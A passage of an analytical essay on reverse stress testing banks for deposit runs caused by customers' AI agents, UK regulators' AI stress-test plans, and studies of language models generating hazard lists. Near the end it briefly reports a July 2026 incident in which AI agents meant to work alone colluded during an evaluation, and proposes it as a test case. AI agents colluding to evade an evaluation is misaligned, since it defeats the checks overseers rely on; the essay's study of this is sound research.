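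From 18 March 2027, regulated firms will also have to report more about the outside suppliers they depend on. The reports should cover an assistant that a bank buys for its customers, but probably not one that customers get directly from a technology company.

### Where the condition could be wrong

The product assumes that only agents on one model leave and all other depositors stay. This is a version of the fixed-reaction assumption, applied to depositors instead of firms.

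Other agents might notice the outflow indirectly, from slow payments, a falling share price or a bank that suddenly offers savers a better rate. Suppose every pound that leaves causes other depositors to withdraw k pounds. If the model's own agents withdraw a share w of deposits, the formula for forced gilt sales gives a total outflow of

w ÷ (1 − k)

The formula holds until every depositor willing to move has left. If k is 0.5, a first withdrawal of 10% of deposits brings the total to 20%. If half of the agents' money is on one model, agents then need to manage only 20% of deposits to cause this, not 40%. The bank that calculated an outflow of 8% would also fail if k were 0.6, even if its five apps really used five different models.

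How quickly depositors respond matters separately from how strongly they respond. Suppose the first withdrawal is 12% of deposits and k is 0.5. The next two rounds take out 6% and 3%, for a total of 21%. If depositors are people who need a day to hear the news and respond, the bank loses no more than 12% on any one day and has time to raise cash in between. If they are agents that respond within minutes, all three rounds fall on the same day and the bank fails, even though k is the same.

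Reactions could also protect the bank. If it raises its savings rate and this attracts 25p for every pound of its net outflow, k is −0.25, and a first withdrawal of 20% shrinks to a net 16%. The sign of k may depend on whether agents treat a higher rate as a good offer or as a sign of distress. A tester with access to the models could test this, but nobody could determine it from the bank's accounts.

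The product could also mislead by focusing on a shared model. Different models often make the same mistakes, and they hardly need to make a mistake to respond alike to a better interest rate. If agents manage 40% of deposits and all the models move half of what they manage, the outflow is

0.40 × 1.00 × 0.50 = 20%

The total is the same as in the original case, but the remedies differ. Encouraging customers to use a variety of models would help if one model were the problem, but not if the problem were a rate attractive enough for every model to choose. A bank that worked backward from the failure and stopped at the first condition it found might choose the wrong remedy.

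### How close banks are to this

The best recent figures on AI agents in UK finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026), the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the survey found 86% of firms had adopted AI.

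Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results on agents among firms that completed the full survey:

- 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled.
- 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

About 100 firms completed the full survey, so the last figure is about two firms. The number comes from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected to let agents execute trades within the next year.

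These percentages describe the firms' own agents, but the deposit example depends on customers' agents, which could move deposits out of a bank that uses no AI itself. The survey still suggests that banks would probably know little about the models their customers choose, since firms often don't understand in depth even the AI they buy. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, as 凤凰网 reports.

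In March 2026 the FPC asked for more work on agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). By its November meeting, companies in other countries had launched agents for consumers, and some banks had restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. These restrictions reduce *a* directly but also deprive customers of a service they may want.

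The FPC judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. But it warned that even agents acting as intended could speed up deposit movements through "common responses to information or incentives", leaving firms and authorities less time to respond. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, similarly warned on 16 November that agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)).

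Officials have already described how customers' agents could cause a bank run, so it would not be an unforeseen kind of failure for them. The Bank of England's record of the November meeting does not estimate what share of deposits agents manage, or what share would endanger a bank. A backward search finds the dangerous share and shows why the share that agents manage is worth measuring.

### Official plans for AI stress tests

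Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI stress tests in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. It had received 84 written submissions (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026)). The MPs thought the authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed the public and the economy to "serious harm", and wanted them to begin by examining market shocks driven by AI (Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026)).

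The Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability replied in April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the description "wait and see" but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI. The letter described three kinds of work:

- Staff were analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, to see how each might affect the economy and financial markets.
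- They were adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests.
- With authorities abroad, they were simulating markets to learn when AI trading agents would herd and make a crisis worse.

The scenario analysis starts with a possible future for AI and works forward to its consequences. The cyber and operational tests generally assume a disruption and examine how firms recover. In the simulations, staff look for the conditions that produce a bad outcome, herding. The simulations come closest to a backward search, but the letter includes no defined failure, such as a bank running out of cash, and the agents trade securities instead of moving deposits.

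Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said the Bank of England was "grasping the nettle" to some extent. She criticised the Treasury more sharply for its delay in bringing AI and cloud companies under the rules for critical suppliers (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

The Bank of England can fairly reply that a large test would be premature while few agents control much money. That defence holds only if the Bank notices when this changes. Its survey with the FCA runs every two years, and a share that doubled annually would go from 10% to 40% between surveys. Measuring how much money customers' agents manage would cost much less than a full stress test, and would show when the full test was due.

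The Bank of England's next system-wide exploratory scenario might be about AI. In a 2024 exercise of this kind, about 50 firms compared their reactions. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that officials were discussing AI among other ideas and had not made a decision. The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a recession that officials wrote in advance. An exercise on agents that followed the same pattern would also start with a shock and run forward. It could still expose mismatched expectations, but the firms could not report how their customers' agents would behave unless someone tested the agents too.

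If the 2027 operational stress test, which will include frontier AI, resembles the 2026 exercise on cloud failures, it will start from a disrupted service and examine how firms would restore it. In related work that the FPC described in November, staff and firms are identifying the minimum payment and market activities that must continue after a severe disruption, whatever its source. Both would start from an outcome, but that outcome is a disruption, whereas in the deposit example every payment system works perfectly and the money leaves faster as a result.

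None of these plans, as the Bank of England has described them, starts from a bank's failure and works back to the behaviour of AI agents. The market simulations would need the least change to do this. Staff could give the simulated agents savings accounts, define failure as a 20% outflow, and vary the agents' models, instructions and share of deposits until the bank failed. They would also have to choose what news the agents read, and they could find a dangerous story only if a person or program had written it.

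## Whether AI models can lengthen the list of causes

A language model could write thousands of dangerous news stories, or other possible causes of failure, overnight. If people's imagination limits a backward search, this might be the remedy. Sceptics reply that models learn from what people have written, so they will mostly repeat causes someone has already described.

An AI model that only repeats published causes could still help a bank, because a small risk team's list probably omits many of them. A model has to go beyond published work only to identify a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

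### Stress scenarios from a language model

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) tested language models' ability to write economic stress scenarios. Soleimani wrote 30 templates, each specifying a type of crisis and a range for how far growth should fall short of forecasts. For each G7 country, a model used the template to produce figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, an explanation, and a list of vulnerable industries. A formula then converted the figures into investment losses. A later version of the paper uses scenarios from August 2026.

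The templates largely determined how bad the scenarios were. At each level of severity, the average growth shortfall generated by the main model, GPT-5.6-luna, was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the range, although the prompt included an instruction not to default to the middle. The ten worst scenarios for the main portfolio all came from one template about a crisis spreading from emerging markets. None of the ten would have appeared if Soleimani had not thought of that template.

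When Soleimani removed the ranges, the average shortfall dropped from 3.85 percentage points to 2.20, yet the model still labelled 95% of the scenarios "severe". A bank that asks a model for a severe scenario without saying how severe may therefore get the kind of mild scenario that reverse stress tests were meant to prevent.

The model supplied the explanations and the industries. It most often named banks, commercial property and construction, which a risk committee would probably have named anyway. Soleimani did not measure whether any of the ideas were new, and says the results do not show that the scenarios are good. The method also works forward from a crisis to a loss, so it does not show what causes a model would propose if it started from a bank's failure.

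### Hazard lists compared with those of experts

A full comparison between a model and a team of experts needs four counts: the causes only the model found, those only the experts found, those both found, and those both missed. Most studies give only some of these.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) compared risks generated by language models with 244 risks of AI companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. The models generated matches for 108 of the 244 risks (44%), so they missed more than half of what the practitioners found. The researchers then based their quality ratings on the matched risks, so a risk that no practitioner had listed could not improve a model's score, however good it was.

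One of the risks rated most novel was that users might rely so heavily on a chatbot that their real friendships suffer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had already documented this. Raters can't tell from their own surprise whether anyone has had an idea before.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on industrial cases in which a car's motor produces force the driver did not ask for. The models had to describe what could happen, who was at risk and how serious the danger was. They identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but the best score for reproducing the experts' chain of events was 0.20 out of 1. Because the test scored models against the experts' answers, it also gave no credit for a hazard the experts had missed.

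The models were also unreliable at deciding which dangers mattered. Given a few worked examples, they wrongly rated 15% of the dangers that needed special safety measures as needing none. When they were also asked to write out their reasoning, the share rose to 41%. A bank that used such a model to narrow down its scenarios could discard a real danger that the model had helped to find.

Other comparisons are mixed:

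- *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models wrote for hazard and operability studies made sense.
- Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tested a more structured method on a small manufacturing case. It did better than an off-the-shelf model but found a less complete set of hazards than experts working alone.
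- *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of methods that ask how each part of a product could fail, describes a study in which ChatGPT identified failures that human analysts had missed. The case studies included electric scooters and car seats.

Models can evidently add to an experts' list, then, but these results do not show how often the additions are both real and important.

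### Estimating what both missed

Two lists can give a rough estimate of the causes missing from both. Suppose a bank's experts list 40 causes and a model lists 50, with 20 on both lists. The model found half of the experts' causes. If it found half of all the causes there are, its 50 causes imply a total of 100:

Total = experts' list × model's list ÷ causes on both = 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

The two lists together contain 70 different causes, so about 30 are missing.

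The estimate assumes that the experts and the model find causes independently. But the model learned from people's writing, so it is likely to find the same well-known causes as the experts. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. A mechanism that neither could have thought of does not affect the estimate.

Someone also has to decide when two causes are the same. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had language models carry out STPA, the method for finding unsafe commands in a system. An early version of their software reported no agreement between two models because they had named the same controllers differently. Even after the researchers switched to comparing words, the software's match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning.

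Their software also shows how to get a model to go beyond its first answers. For every command in the system, the software creates a blank entry for each of the four ways a command can be unsafe, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The analyses listed 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system. But the model also draws the diagram of who controls what, and the software creates no entries for a controller that the diagram omits.

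### Who should write the first list

A model's list could also stop people from thinking of causes on their own. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from a model's analysis will spend most of their time checking it, adopt its categories and doubt any hazard it left out. Siddique derived these effects from earlier research on automation and did not measure them in safety teams.

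A simple calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose experts working alone find 60% of the causes and a model finds 50%, independently of each other. Together they find

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

If reading the model's list first reduces the share of causes the experts find themselves from 60% to 20%, the combined share falls to 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60%, no better than the experts alone. With any larger reduction, using the model would lower the share of causes found.

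Siddique suggests that people work separately from the model, or finish their own analysis before asking it to find gaps. The premortem works in a similar way.

Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that a model's list can help people think of risks. They gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a list of risks to build on. The six teams given a model-generated list found more risks, including more risks to society as a whole, than the five given the practitioners' list. Every team started from a list, so the experiment does not show whether teams would have done even better without one.

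Combining the two sources afterwards is also difficult. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) compared language models with a specialist program for diagnosing industrial faults. The two disagreed in 394 of 1,050 cases, of which the program was right in 295 and the language model in 99. Even when the language model could see the program's answer, it failed to use 140 of the 295 correct ones. Diagnosis is easier to score than a hazard list because each fault has a known answer. A bank that lets a model merge its experts' ideas with the model's own might therefore never notice which good ideas it had lost.

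### Similar ideas from different models

Asking several models should produce a longer list of causes, unless their answers largely overlap. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to many models and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes using the same phrases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is weaker than it looks. The original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20% to 32% of them still counted as highly similar. The original study's pairs counted as highly similar two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Neither study measured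 how similar people's answers would have been.

Their results suggest that asking a model for many ideas at once can yield less obvious ones. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The answers included 37 different comparisons in all, but 26 of them appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. A risk manager who asks for the most likely cause of failure may get the same obvious answer every time. Asking for 50 causes and reading the unusual ones would probably be more useful.

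Sameness matters more when the model listing causes resembles the agents under test. In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, AI agents often went wrong when a red label meant good news. A model with the same weakness might never list that label as a danger, because it would read red as bad news. It might still list the label if its training data included warnings about confusing colours, just as people can know about an optical illusion and still see it. A model from another developer may share the weakness.

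Soleimani warns that if many institutions use similar models and prompts, their scenarios may converge. This would also mislead supervisors who pool the lists, because the combined list would look more complete than it is. In the example of 110 banks naming 550 causes, 22 causes appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next cause named would be new was about 4%. If most of the banks had copied their causes from the same model, perhaps only five causes would have appeared once, and the estimate would have dropped below 1%.

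### Why a proof is easier to check than a failure

Language models can do more than repeat what people have written. In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and contributed new findings in science. Some of the mathematical results were counterexamples, single cases that disprove a rule experts had expected to hold. A counterexample is rather like a scenario in which a seemingly safe bank fails.

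Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculation, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. A model's bad attempts therefore do little harm, even if there are thousands of them, because the checker rejects them. But a bank has no such checker for most proposed failures. It can calculate whether a 24% outflow would exhaust its cash, but not whether a particular rumour would make depositors leave.

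Suppose a model proposes 1,000 causes of failure, of which ten are real. Suppose also that a panel of experts recognises 80% of the real ones and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. The panel keeps eight real causes and 99 false ones, so only about 7% of its list is real. It also rejects two real causes, probably the strangest ones.

A physical mechanism nobody had thought of can be easy to confirm once someone proposes it. At Moerdijk, a model might have suggested that the warming liquid would react with the new catalyst, and a laboratory could have tested this before the restart. Confidence in a bank is much harder to test, because the experiment would mean causing a bank run.

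Siddique points out that nobody can verify, before a system enters service, that an analysis has found every way the system could cause harm. This differs from disproving a conjecture, where one counterexample is enough. An AI model that proposes excellent causes can therefore lengthen the list without showing that it is complete.

### Testing models on incidents they have not read about

Soleimani suggests generating scenarios for a past period and comparing them with what happened. The fairest way to apply this test to causes of failure would be to use incidents that occurred after the model's training data ended. Asking a current model about the 2022 pension fund crisis would show little, because its training data probably includes the official reports.

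The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would make a good test case. Researchers could take a model trained only on data from before the attack, cut off its internet access and give it the plans for the evaluation. They would tell it that agents meant to work alone had worked together, and ask for 20 possible explanations. They could then score its answers against the causes identified in METR's investigation, which were a shared service, some impossible tasks and a check that the agents wrongly believed existed. "The agents colluded" would get no credit because it only repeats what the model was told.

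The description would have to come from documents written before the incident, because anyone who knew the cause might unintentionally draw attention to the shared service. Researchers could also detect vague answers by comparing each real cause with the lists for other incidents. An explanation such as "poor oversight" would match the causes of nearly all incidents.

One incident could be luck, so the test would need dozens. For each, the researchers would also check whether the people responsible had listed the cause in their own risk assessments. The results for 40 incidents might look like this:

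| | Model listed the cause | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| People had listed it | 14 | 8 |
| People had missed it | 6 | 12 |

Here the model found six of the 18 causes that people had missed. The test can also identify the 12 that both missed, because the incident showed what the causes were. Comparing the two lists alone would give only an estimate of how many causes both had missed.

Researchers would then search for earlier descriptions of those six causes. If all six were already in print, the model would have helped these firms by passing on existing knowledge. Any cause not already in print would be new to everyone. Researchers should count interaction failures separately, since a model might be good at identifying broken parts but poor at identifying failures that arise when firms react to one another.
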